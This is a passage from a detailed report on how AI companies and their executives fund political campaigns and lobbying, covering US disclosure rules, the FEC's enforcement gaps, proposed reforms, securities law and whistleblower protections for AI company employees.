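InfluenceMap's sources do not include campaign finance filings, and official lobbying registers were only a proposed addition, so its method could probably have found the Brockmans' gift only through news reports. The method is good at finding companies that tell the public one thing and officials another, but an AI version would also have to track political donations.

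### What an AI version would need

The hardest part would be choosing a benchmark. InfluenceMap's benchmarks are the findings of the IPCC (the UN's climate science panel) and the policies of governments carrying out the Paris Agreement. There is no comparable scientific consensus on which AI policies are necessary, and governments disagree. Public Citizen notes that President Trump signed an order in 2025 attempting to bar states from regulating AI. California passed its own AI law, SB 53, the same year. A company that opposed SB 53 would score well if measured against Trump's order and badly if measured against California's law.

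Researchers could avoid this problem by using each company's own statements as the benchmark. The score would then measure consistency, and Meta would do well because it openly opposes most AI regulation and funds candidates who agree. Readers would need a separate grade to judge whether Meta's policy is good. The Future of Life Institute combines the two, since its top grade requires a company to advocate stronger safety standards.

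A useful tracker would keep separate records of a company's own payments, its executives' gifts, its investors' gifts and its trade associations' lobbying. Each entry should give a date, name the exact policy and state whether the evidence is a filing, an admission, a private message or an inference.

This would take less work than InfluenceMap's database, which contains more than 200,000 pieces of evidence. InfluenceMap collects up to several hundred items on each organisation, so covering the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* might take a few thousand. Much of the work would be on state legislatures, where companies have fought over most of the important AI bills and federal reports would not help.

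### Common errors

The policy page of the *AI Safety Index* shows how easily political money can be misattributed. It lists Brockman's role in Leading the Future under OpenAI, although he and his wife gave the money personally, and includes Chris Lehane's statement that the company does not directly fund any super PACs. Its entry for Meta leaves out the tens of millions of dollars that Meta had put into several super PACs from its own accounts.

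The same error can make a company's gift look personal. NOTUS and Bloomberg Government both reported Andreessen Horowitz's first $25 million as gifts from its two founders, but the filing lists the firm's management company as the contributor. The firm's stake in OpenAI also doesn't make its gift a gift from OpenAI. Sledge keeps payers separate by listing Dario Amodei's $1 million gift to a super PAC apart from Anthropic's restricted gifts to a nonprofit.

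Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) probably counted $45 million from Meta twice. It reported that Meta was putting $65 million into two new super PACs after giving $45 million to another, which would make $110 million. Later reporting gave $65 million as the total for all of Meta's committees, including the $45 million. Rozen calls Public First Action a political action committee, but it is a nonprofit. Readers might wrongly expect it to publish its donors.

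Comparing statements from different years can make a change of mind look like a contradiction. OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 and asked California to strengthen it in 2026. An article that described both positions without dates would make the company look hypocritical. InfluenceMap's five-year limit reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Under that limit, OpenAI's September 2022 requests on the EU AI Act would still count until September 2027, though they would carry less weight than its newer positions.

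Relying on records creates a bias against companies that take part in public debate, because they leave more of them. The *AI Safety Index* has detailed entries for Anthropic and OpenAI, but its entry for Elon Musk's xAI consists mostly of "No public stance". That label may only mean that the researchers missed something, since the Index also gives it to OpenAI on SB 53, a bill the company opposed. Some kinds of influence also leave few records. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* counts hiring former policymakers and retaliating against whistleblowers as forms of influence. A tracker should mark a company with no records as "unknown", since it may have used channels that leave no public record.

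### The watchdogs' own interests

Many of the organisations that look for position gaps also campaign on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, five months before it published its latest grades. Musk was an early supporter of the institute, according to Carrier Management (2025), but this does not seem to have helped his company, which received an F. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven expert graders, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws and has criticised OpenAI. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether hers differed from the others.

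News articles also quote people with a stake in the dispute. The critic in Rozen's article worked for Guardrails Alliance, a rival of Leading the Future. Stan reports that OpenAI employees had said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. NOTUS quoted Brad Carson, a co-founder of the Anthropic-funded Public First network, predicting that Leading the Future would fail. Both articles identify the speaker's side, but Rozen does not mention who funds Guardrails Alliance.

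News organisations can have interests of their own. The New York Times, which obtained Brockman's Slack message, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. The lawsuit might make its editors keener to run stories about OpenAI, but it doesn't change whether Brockman wrote the message. His representative declined the paper's request for comment.

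## What disclosure rules reveal, what they miss and how they could change

What outsiders can learn about a political payment depends mostly on what kind of organisation received it. Leading the Future had to report its donors, but its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, did not have to, so the best evidence about the nonprofit's corporate funders is still one disputed text message.

### One dollar from donor to advertisement

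If a dollar Greg Brockman gave to Leading the Future in September 2025 helped pay for a text message to voters in Oklahoma, public records would show most of the steps between the donation and the message. Nobody can trace a single dollar, because the group pools its donations.

A super PAC must give the Federal Election Commission (FEC) the name, employer and address of everyone who donates more than $200 in a year. Leading the Future therefore reported Brockman's gift, but not until January, because many committees file only twice in a year without federal elections. It then moved much of its money to its two party arms, Think Big and American Mission, and all three groups reported the transfers. By early November 2026, it had sent each arm $20 million, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

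Super PACs report their advertising much sooner than their donors. Once they have spent $10,000 on a race, they have 48 hours to tell the FEC, and in the last weeks before a vote they have 24 hours to report anything over $1,000. On 10 June, American Mission (2026) reported two payments, of $101,980.44 and $118,636.11, for text messages and other media about Kevin Hern, a Republican Senate candidate in Oklahoma. Both went to Summit Ridge Media Group, a company whose address is a rented mailbox in Reno, Nevada. The report doesn't show who wrote or sent the messages.

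Voters see even less, because an advertisement has to name American Mission but not Leading the Future or Brockman, and it might not mention AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns by the AI super PACs and their opponents. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission was backing its "MAGA warrior" in Texas. The opposing committees, which Public First Action funds, also changed their tone on President Trump to suit the audience. The Brennan Center says the AI and cryptocurrency industries routinely run advertisements unrelated to their business. The two industries have put more than $321 million into their super PACs this election cycle.

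The Public First Action network calls for more transparency from AI companies, but its election money is harder to trace than Leading the Future's, because donors give first to a nonprofit and that step isn't disclosed. By Koltai's figures, the nonprofit passed $15.4 million to its Democratic super PAC, $7.9 million to its Republican one and $1 million to its lead committee. The super PACs reported the nonprofit as the source. If the group has kept Anthropic's gifts out of elections, as the company requires, all $24.3 million came from other donors, and voters don't know who most of them are.

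### What the other records leave out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports with Congress listing the bills they lobbied on and the offices they contacted. The reports do not have to name individual officials or include any wording the lobbyists proposed.

The Act requires a trade association that lobbies to name any member that pays it more than $5,000 in a quarter towards lobbying and takes an active part in planning that work. The association does not have to name a member that only pays its dues. Advertisements that urge the public to support a bill do not count as contact with lawmakers, so an advertising campaign for preemption by Build American AI would not by itself trigger a lobbying report.

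Vague descriptions in disclosure filings hide some AI lobbying. Public Citizen found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI in 2025. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) adds that many other lobbyists probably described AI-related work with phrases such as "energy infrastructure".

Nonprofits file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone can request. It lists a group's income, the grants it made and its best-paid contractors. This can expose arrangements like the one described in Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, where a nonprofit sent most of its money to the consultancy that had created it. But the public version omits donors' names, and since 2020 a 501(c)(4) has not had to give those names to the IRS. A grant from another nonprofit will appear on that donor's own return, but private companies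 file no equivalent public return.

| Records | What they show | Longest usual delay | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC reports to the FEC | Donors and payments above $200 | About seven months in a year without federal elections | Donors to a nonprofit that gives, and firms that a contractor pays |
| Federal lobbying reports | Client, spending, bills and offices contacted | 20 days after the quarter | Which side the client took, and any wording it proposed |
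| Form 990 | Income, grants and leading contractors | Almost two years | Donors' names |
| California campaign reports | Donors to state candidates' and ballot-measure committees, and some donors to nonprofits | Months, but 24 hours for large gifts near an election | Who pays for campaigns that avoid candidates and ballot measures |
| EU Transparency Register | A range for lobbying costs, EU laws of interest, memberships | About a year | What the organisation asked officials to change |

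Federal records also omit spending on state elections. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* notes that its record total excludes Meta's $65 million for this reason.

California law requires more disclosure of political money that passes through nonprofits than federal law does. A nonprofit that spends more than $50,000 in a year on state elections generally has to report the donors behind that spending. An advertisement about a ballot measure must name the committee's largest contributors. Because of these rules, the child safety coalition's February flyer named OpenAI in small print. The March emails did not mention a ballot measure, which is probably why the coalition could leave OpenAI's name out.

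Lobbying reports in California list bills but not the client's position. The legislature's published analyses provide some of this information by listing organisations that have registered support or opposition. Google, for example, registered a position of "Oppose Unless Amended" on SB 1047. Congress keeps no comparable list.

In Brussels, lobbyists who want to meet a commissioner or a senior official must join the EU's Transparency Register. The European Commission also publishes a list of these meetings. A complete register entry for OpenAI in 2022 would have shown an interest in the AI Act, but none of the changes that OpenAI requested in its white paper.

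### The Delaware companies

The Campaign Legal Center (2026) asked the FEC on 5 May to investigate the mailbox company in Reno and a similar company used by Think Big. The Center, which campaigns for stricter election finance rules, accused American Mission and Think Big of using the companies to hide whom they were really paying.

Summit Ridge Media Group and Lantern Production Consultants both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025. By the end of April, Summit Ridge had received over $4.1 million from American Mission, about 94% of that super PAC's spending. Lantern, whose address is a mailbox in Sparks, Nevada, had received $6.5 million from Think Big, or 97% of that super PAC's spending. The super PACs reported paying the two companies for polling, television advertising, direct mail, text messages, consulting and banking fees. Neither company had a website, and the Center could find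 only one other client for either of them, a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funds.

By late October the sums had grown to $17.4 million for Summit Ridge and $21.3 million for Lantern, according to The Intercept's analysis, which Bot Mutiny summarises. The total is $38.7 million, so the usual figure of "more than $30 million" in accounts of the case is low.

The complaint rests on a federal law that requires a committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. But contractors hire other contractors, and in 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list everyone its media firm paid, because the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. The Center argues that neither Summit Ridge nor Lantern meets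 any of these conditions.

It cites several cases in which the FEC took action. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996, hired a phone-bank company connected to the white supremacist David Duke and paid it through his media firm to keep the company's name out of his reports. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a contractor to pay an Iowa state senator. In both cases the FEC knew who had really received the money, but the Center does not name anyone who received money through Summit Ridge or Lantern.

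A less helpful precedent dates from 2022, when three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about Donald Trump's campaign committee. They thought a committee had to name the final recipient only if the intermediary company was a mere conduit. The Campaign Legal Center (2022) sued the FEC over the dismissal, warning that it would encourage other campaigns to do the same. That case was still pending when the Center filed its new complaint.

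The evidence that the two companies are not ordinary contractors is strong but circumstantial. The Center concedes that public records do not show whether they have officers or employees of their own. A new firm could legitimately act as a general contractor for one client and hire specialists to do the work. But it would be odd for two such firms to open on the same day and make themselves impossible for other customers to find.

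Leading the Future defended its tactics as legal in a statement to WIRED and did not respond to The Intercept. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that the real contractors may want to avoid publicity, or may fear losing clients who expect them to work for only one party. Either would be a fairly ordinary business reason, but the law makes no exception for them.

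If the names showed that a candidate's campaign and a super PAC had used the same contractor, outsiders could check whether the two had coordinated illegally. The names might also identify the vendor that used a fake news site and lost its work with Leading the Future, if one of the super PACs had paid for that work. But the complaint concerns only the recipients of the money, so even if the Center wins completely, the public won't learn who funded Build American AI.

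### Whether the FEC can act

The FEC has six seats and needs four members to open an investigation. It lost its quorum in spring 2025 and had only two members throughout the 2026 campaign. The Senate expected to vote on the evening of 7 December 2026 on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would restore the quorum (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). Before the vote, Issue One welcomed their confirmation in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*.

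New members would inherit more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Delaware case is not close to that limit, because American Mission made its first payments for advertising in December 2025. The vote would be a harder problem, because an FEC with exactly four members could open an investigation only if all of them agreed.

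The Center could also sue the FEC. Federal law allows this if the FEC has not acted on a complaint within 120 days, a period that ended on 2 September. If the FEC then ignores a court order, the Center can sue the super PACs directly. This process takes years, so it would not have revealed before the November election which firms had made the advertisements.

The FEC published reports throughout, so the Center and The Intercept could add up the payments, but the FEC could not punish anyone who left something out of a report.

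### What each reform would have exposed

Secret spending on elections rose from less than $5 million in 2006 to more than $1.9 billion in 2024, according to *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (Sen. Whitehouse's office, 2026). The bill would require companies, unions, super PACs and other groups to disclose more. Earlier versions would have required any group that spends significant sums on elections, including a nonprofit that passes money to a super PAC, to name donors of $10,000 or more.

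Arizona already has a law of this kind, Proposition 211, which voters passed in 2022 with about 72% of the vote. A group that spends more than $50,000 on media in a statewide campaign must name the original source of contributions above $5,000, even if the money has passed through several organisations. Donors receive a warning and have 21 days to opt out of having their money used for campaigning.

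These rules would have revealed the donors behind Public First Action's $24.3 million. They probably would not have shown whether OpenAI paid Build American AI, because they apply to election spending and Build American AI has mostly run ads promoting a policy. Anthropic's gifts might also have gone undisclosed, since earlier versions of the DISCLOSE Act exempted donors who barred the use of their money in elections, if the group kept that money in a separate account. The exemption would at least have required Public First Action to separate the money, which is better than relying on the group's word.

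Revealing Build American AI's funders would take a disclosure rule that covers paid campaigns about legislation. New York requires some organisations that lobby there to name their larger funders. Congress could require the same of any group that spends more than, say, $1 million on advertisements about a federal bill.

Federal rules could require lobbyists to report which side they take on each bill. This is practical, since lobbyists in Colorado and Iowa already declare whether a client supports or opposes a bill. Such a rule would have shown whether OpenAI's lobbyists supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which the company's Chris Lehane praised without quite endorsing. It would also have shown whether TechNet asked for preemption of state laws without federal rules while Google, one of its members, wanted both preemption and federal rules.

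"Support" and "oppose" are too crude to show what a company wants from a bill. Meta could have declared support for the Kids Online Safety Act while seeking an amendment that gave the industry immunity. Readers would have learned little from Anthropic's "Support if Amended" position on SB 1047 without its seven-page letter. A better rule would make companies publish any wording they send to lawmakers. It would also cover the bill that Anthropic was reportedly promoting quietly in October.

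**Faster reporting** would have revealed the Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future sooner. If the group had filed monthly in 2025, the gift would have become public on 20 October, 38 days after they made it instead of 140. Members of Congress could then have seen the amount before the year's second attempt to block state AI laws. Some groups deliberately time their filings so that voters can't see their donors until after an election, which is legal. The Campaign Legal Center says the super PAC Lead Left did this when it spent over $2.4 million in Democratic primaries. Issue One wants political advertisers to disclose their donors before Election Day. A 24-hour rule for large gifts would achieve that for super PACs, but not for nonprofits that don't have to name their donors.

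**Naming subcontractors.** In 2021 the Campaign Legal Center petitioned the FEC to make more committees report the firms their contractors pay. Under that rule, committees would have had to name the firms that Summit Ridge and Lantern paid, even if nobody proved the two companies were shams. It might be the easiest of these reforms to enact, because the FEC could adopt it without Congress if it had enough members who agreed.

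In its September report on the AI industry, the Campaign Legal Center recommends stronger transparency rules, better enforcement of the ban on coordination between outside groups and candidates, and an end to unlimited spending by companies and billionaires. Only the transparency rules would have revealed any of the gaps between what AI companies say and what they fund. No evidence has emerged that AI super PACs broke the coordination ban. Spending limits would have barred the Brockmans' $25 million gift, but the Supreme Court would first have to reverse itself, or the country would have to amend the Constitution.

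In *The Politics of AI*, the lawyer Bauer (2026) proposes tightening the ban on political contributions by federal contractors, a narrower restriction that he thinks the Supreme Court might accept. Contractors have been barred from making these contributions since 1940, but he calls the ban a prohibition "largely in name only". He says the tighter ban could cover companies like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because they sell services to the government.

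OpenAI says it has never given to a super PAC, but as a federal contractor it is legally barred from doing so. The ban may also be one reason Anthropic kept its gifts out of elections. It does not stop executives from giving their own money, so a stricter version might simply lead to more personal gifts like Brockman's.

### What companies and shareholders can do

A company can disclose more than the law requires. In its June statement, OpenAI promised that if it starts making political donations, "we will be transparent about it". The promise is welcome but vague. A proper policy would commit the company to listing every payment to a super PAC, 501(c)(4) nonprofit, ballot committee or trade association, and to naming the executive who approved it. Under such a policy, OpenAI would have published its payments to the child safety coalition before the coalition emailed anyone, and Meta would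 have had to list the $25 million it got back.

It would also help if companies published their position on each important bill, with the date and any amendments they requested. Companies sometimes do this already. Outsiders can judge what Anthropic wanted from SB 1047 mainly because of its letters on the bill.

Investors often ask companies for a trade association alignment report, in which a company compares its own positions with those of every association it pays and explains what it will do about conflicts. Google would have to cover CCIA's opposition to the RAISE Act and whatever TechNet requested on preemption, and Microsoft would have to explain its membership of Tech:NYC. Because the companies would write these reports themselves, they would probably interpret "aligned" generously in some cases.

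Shareholders of public companies can propose such reports and vote on them, though the votes are usually advisory. At Microsoft in 2021, a proposal for a report on whether its lobbying matched its policies got about 38% of the vote, which is a lot for a proposal the board opposed. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed lobbying reports at Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, and lost. They had little chance of winning, because some shares in those companies carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposes gets about 20% if the other shareholders split evenly. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold slightly more than half the votes there. A low result at either company is therefore weak evidence of what ordinary investors want.

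With its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic becomes subject to regular financial reporting, legal liability for misleading investors and, eventually, shareholder proposals. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2020, shareholders can submit a proposal only if they have held at least $25,000 in shares for a year, or smaller amounts for longer. Someone who bought on the first day would not qualify until November 2027. The right to submit proposals may be weaker by then, because the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested in 2025 that companies might be able to exclude all advisory proposals.

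Anthropic's stock listing does not require it to disclose its political spending, because no SEC rule requires any company to do so. For years, Congress has used spending bills to stop the SEC from writing such a rule. OpenAI's shareholders have even fewer rights than Anthropic's because OpenAI is still private.

### When a misleading statement becomes a securities matter

Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, but it generally permits silence. The Supreme Court confirmed in Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024) that a company can commit fraud under the main federal rule by telling a half-truth, but not by saying nothing. A company that never mentions its lobbying is therefore safer than one that describes it misleadingly, so cautious lawyers have a reason to recommend saying less.

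FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, shows how political secrecy can lead to liability. It gave about $60 million to Generation Now, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit secretly controlled by Larry Householder, who later became speaker of the Ohio House. Householder then pushed through a 2019 law that gave roughly $1.3 billion to two nuclear plants connected to the company. When federal agents arrested him in July 2020, FirstEnergy's shares lost about a third of their value in two days.

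The company admitted its part in the bribery in 2021 and paid a $230 million penalty. In 2024 it agreed to pay another $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors. Shareholders also sued, arguing that the company had presented the law as an ordinary legislative success while hiding how it got the law passed. A judge let them sue as a group, but an appeals court overturned that decision in August 2025. It held that the judge had wrongly treated the case as one about failing to disclose information, when it was mainly about misleading statements, and told him to reconsider whether the shareholders could sue as a group.

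The AI cases are very different from this. Nobody has accused an AI company of bribing a legislator, and the sums are tiny relative to the companies' value. The Campaign Legal Center puts OpenAI's value at close to $1 trillion, so a $25 million gift would be about 0.0025% of it, too little to matter to an investor for its size alone. General statements such as "we support thoughtful regulation" are also too vague for a court to call false.

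A specific denial carries more risk. If OpenAI had secretly funded Build American AI, its denial would be false, and investors who bought shares could argue that it had misled them. They would still have to show that the payment mattered to the company's value. A payment might matter far more than its size suggests if it were illegal, because the company could lose government contracts, but probably not if it were legal and only embarrassing.

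Anthropic now faces a stricter standard for its prospectus, because investors who sue over a false statement of material fact in it do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Anthropic told investors that it supports regulation that could slow its growth. If it were secretly paying to defeat such regulation, that statement would be misleading, and perhaps material, since the rules could affect when it can release its products. There is no evidence of such payments.

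### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

The AI cases offer some evidence that disclosure can change behaviour. Two of the fourteen organisations in the child safety coalition resigned when they learned that OpenAI was paying for it. Brockman stopped giving to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees learned of his donation and objected. But the other twelve organisations stayed, at least at first, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave another $25 million to Leading the Future less than two weeks after its first donor report.

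About three-quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio told Data for Progress, a polling group, that they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC, Bot Mutiny reports. Guardrails Alliance, a rival of Leading the Future, commissioned the poll, and people are not good at predicting how one fact would change their vote. But the super PACs' strategists left AI out of their advertisements, presumably for a reason, which also suggests that voters would care.

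Reviews of climate lobbying are the closest precedent for alignment reports. In 2019, under pressure from investors, Shell published a review of 19 trade associations. It found a serious conflict with one, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, and left that group. It stayed in nine others with which it found some conflict, promising to argue for its position from the inside. The result was modest, but the review gave investors a list they could return to the following year to ask what had come of that promise.

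In the FirstEnergy case, investors punished a crime and the likely loss of a subsidy, so the case doesn't show that they punish legal secrecy. Some investors may prefer secrecy if they think political influence is profitable and publicity would weaken it. Investor pressure is therefore most likely to work where a contradiction between a company's public positions and its political spending threatens something investors already value, such as the company's ability to hire researchers.

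Disclosure rules can also move money instead of stopping it. Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesman for Public First, told The Intercept in October that "Leading the Future is going dark", meaning that its spending was moving out of sight. He works for a rival group and offered no proof in that article. But the risk is real, because if Congress made super PACs report within a day and left the rules for nonprofits unchanged, a donor who wanted to avoid attention would have even more reason to choose a nonprofit.

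### The case for donor privacy

In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists, because members identified in the past had faced violence and lost their jobs. Opponents of donor disclosure cite that case to argue that people will not support unpopular causes if doing so puts them in danger.

The most important recent decision is Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021). California required charities to disclose their largest donors confidentially to the state attorney general. The foundation, part of a conservative network associated with the businessman Charles Koch, objected that its supporters had received threats. Evidence in the case showed that the state had accidentally put almost 2,000 of the confidential forms online. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three.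 It held that a state must fit a disclosure rule closely to its purpose, and found that California collected names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to investigate fraud.

The foundation is still bringing such cases. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) again invokes the First Amendment right to associate freely in a complaint against Delaware's election commissioner and attorney general.

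Defenders of disclosure reply that Bonta was about charities in general, not election spending. Even in Citizens United, eight of the nine justices upheld rules requiring spenders to identify themselves. Voters have a strong interest in knowing who is trying to influence their vote, and a rule limited to large election donors fits that purpose much better than California's did. Covering Build American AI would take a rule for advertisements about legislation, which would be more vulnerable because the Court has said less about such rules.

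After the attack on Sam Altman's home, donors in AI politics have reason to fear for their safety, and people on both sides describe their opponents as threats to humanity or to the country. An OpenAI engineer who gives $500 to a group that opposes the company president's super PAC might also reasonably worry about consequences at work. Under the current rules, a super PAC must publicly disclose a gift of that size, while a company can give $20 million to a nonprofit in secret.

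A high disclosure threshold would address most of these privacy concerns. If nonprofits had to name only donors of $10,000 or more, they would have to name the company, but the engineer could stay anonymous. Arizona also lets donors keep their names private if they can show a serious risk of physical harm. Some wealthy individuals would still lose privacy, and a few might give less. That seems reasonable for donors rich enough to pay for a national advertising campaign about AI.

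## Whistleblower protection and pressure from staff

Employees see invoices, draft amendments and emails that disclosure rules don't cover. If OpenAI ever paid Build American AI, for example, someone in its finance department probably knows, even though no public record would show it. But whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct or serious danger, and a company that lobbies against its own public position usually hasn't broken the law.

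The OpenAI employees who objected to Greg Brockman's political giving in 2026 did not have to rely on those laws, because they complained inside the company about a gift listed in public federal records. Some of them also gave money to the other side.

### Who may report what

California's SB 53 gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

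Other employees rely on an older state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects people who report violations of any law. SB 53 forbids AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that any employee who reports such a statement to the authorities is now reporting a violation, which it says was impossible before. The ban does not cover a company's statements about its lobbying or donations.

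Neither California law clearly protects contractors or anyone who goes to the press. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which LawAI considers far too little to deter a large AI developer. Employees can also sue, and SB 53 makes those suits easier to win. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

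The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover contractors, but it is still a bill. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Senator Chuck Grassley. He introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, lists only one AI bill that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. Grassley's bill will lapse in early January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

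The EU's whistleblower directive has explicitly applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects far more people than the California laws, including job applicants, shareholders and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without strictly breaking them.

Two American securities laws also protect whistleblowers. The Dodd-Frank Act covers employees who report possible violations to the SEC in writing, including employees of private companies such as OpenAI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also covers employees who report to a supervisor, but mainly at public companies. Anthropic became one when it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

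| Rules | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Lawsuit, court order, legal fees |
| Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees in California | Violations of any law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Lawsuit, fine of up to $10,000 |
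| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees, contractors | AI security flaws, violations of federal law involving AI, serious dangers | Congress, federal agencies, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The company or public authorities, and the public in limited cases | Compensation, temporary court protection |
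| Dodd-Frank | Anyone may report, but only employees get protection from retaliation | Possible securities violations | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, and possibly 10% to 30% of the penalties collected |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of public companies and of their contractors | Shareholder fraud and related offences | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay |

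### A payment that breaks no law

Suppose Pell Systems, the invented company whose chief executive asked the Senate for compulsory safety tests, secretly pays $3 million for advertisements against state AI laws. Nora Patel, who works in its California finance office, processes the payment and notices the contradiction.

She is probably not a covered employee under SB 53, because she handles invoices. Even if she were, she would struggle to call an advertising campaign a specific danger to the public, since any harm would depend on how Congress voted and what happened afterwards. Section 1102.5 would help only if she had reasonable cause to believe that Pell had broken a law. Companies may legally give to nonprofits, and the chief executive, Ruth Ames, did not lie to the senators when she told them what Congress should do without mentioning what Pell was funding.

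Working in Pell's Dublin office would not help Patel either, because campaigning to change American law does not breach the AI Act or defeat its purpose. The securities laws would require evidence that Pell had misled investors about something important to them.

One extra fact could change the result. If Ames had lied to the committee by saying that Pell paid for no political advertising, she might have committed a crime, and Patel could report it to the authorities. If Pell were a federal contractor and had sent the money to a super PAC, Patel could report an illegal contribution. If Pell had told investors that it funded no political groups, Patel could report that to the SEC. In each case the law would protect her for reporting a false statement or an illegal payment, not for reporting that Pell had contradicted its own policy.

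Patel could raise the matter with her manager, but as they stand, these laws probably would not stop Pell from dismissing her for it. If she sent the invoice to a reporter, Pell could also sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

### Company channels and exit agreements

In May 2024 several of OpenAI's safety leaders resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that one of them, Jan Leike, said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". That month Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, and employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned.

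Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that other OpenAI agreements had required staff to get permission before giving regulators information. SEC rules forbid agreements that obstruct such reports. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline.

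Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In 2024 it said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading AI companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

SB 53 has since made some internal protections compulsory. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) links them to concerns that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised. The largest developers must run an anonymous channel for covered employees, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer accused in it. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the law overall but praises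 it for recognising the need for a secure channel and for making companies tell employees their rights. LawAI adds that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try.

SB 53 requires a channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of the act, so a company could ignore a complaint about its trade association without violating SB 53. An employee might be able to raise the complaint through a general ethics hotline, but would not gain any extra legal protection by doing so.

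Ending non-disparagement agreements did more to protect criticism than disclosure of political secrets. A former OpenAI employee can now call the company's lobbying hypocritical, but publishing an internal lobbying memo to prove it could still breach an ordinary confidentiality agreement.

### What OpenAI's staff did in 2026

During the spring, OpenAI employees complained to the company's global affairs team about its links to Leading the Future and some of its own policy work. In May they confronted the team's head, Chris Lehane, at a meeting that one employee described to Transformer as tense. They wanted OpenAI to explain its relationship with the group.

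On 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of the statement distancing the company from Leading the Future, according to Lovely. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, welcomed it and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the group. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, thought employees could show the statement to congressional staff who believed the group spoke for OpenAI. Jain also thought it criticised Leading the Future's tactics, which was a generous reading because the statement condemned astroturfing in general and did not accuse the group of it.

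Ten days later, Brockman wrote in his Slack message that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of it on 30 September, when Theodore Schleifer and Mike Isaac reported it in The New York Times. Two days later, Lovely published an account in Semafor based on internal Slack messages.

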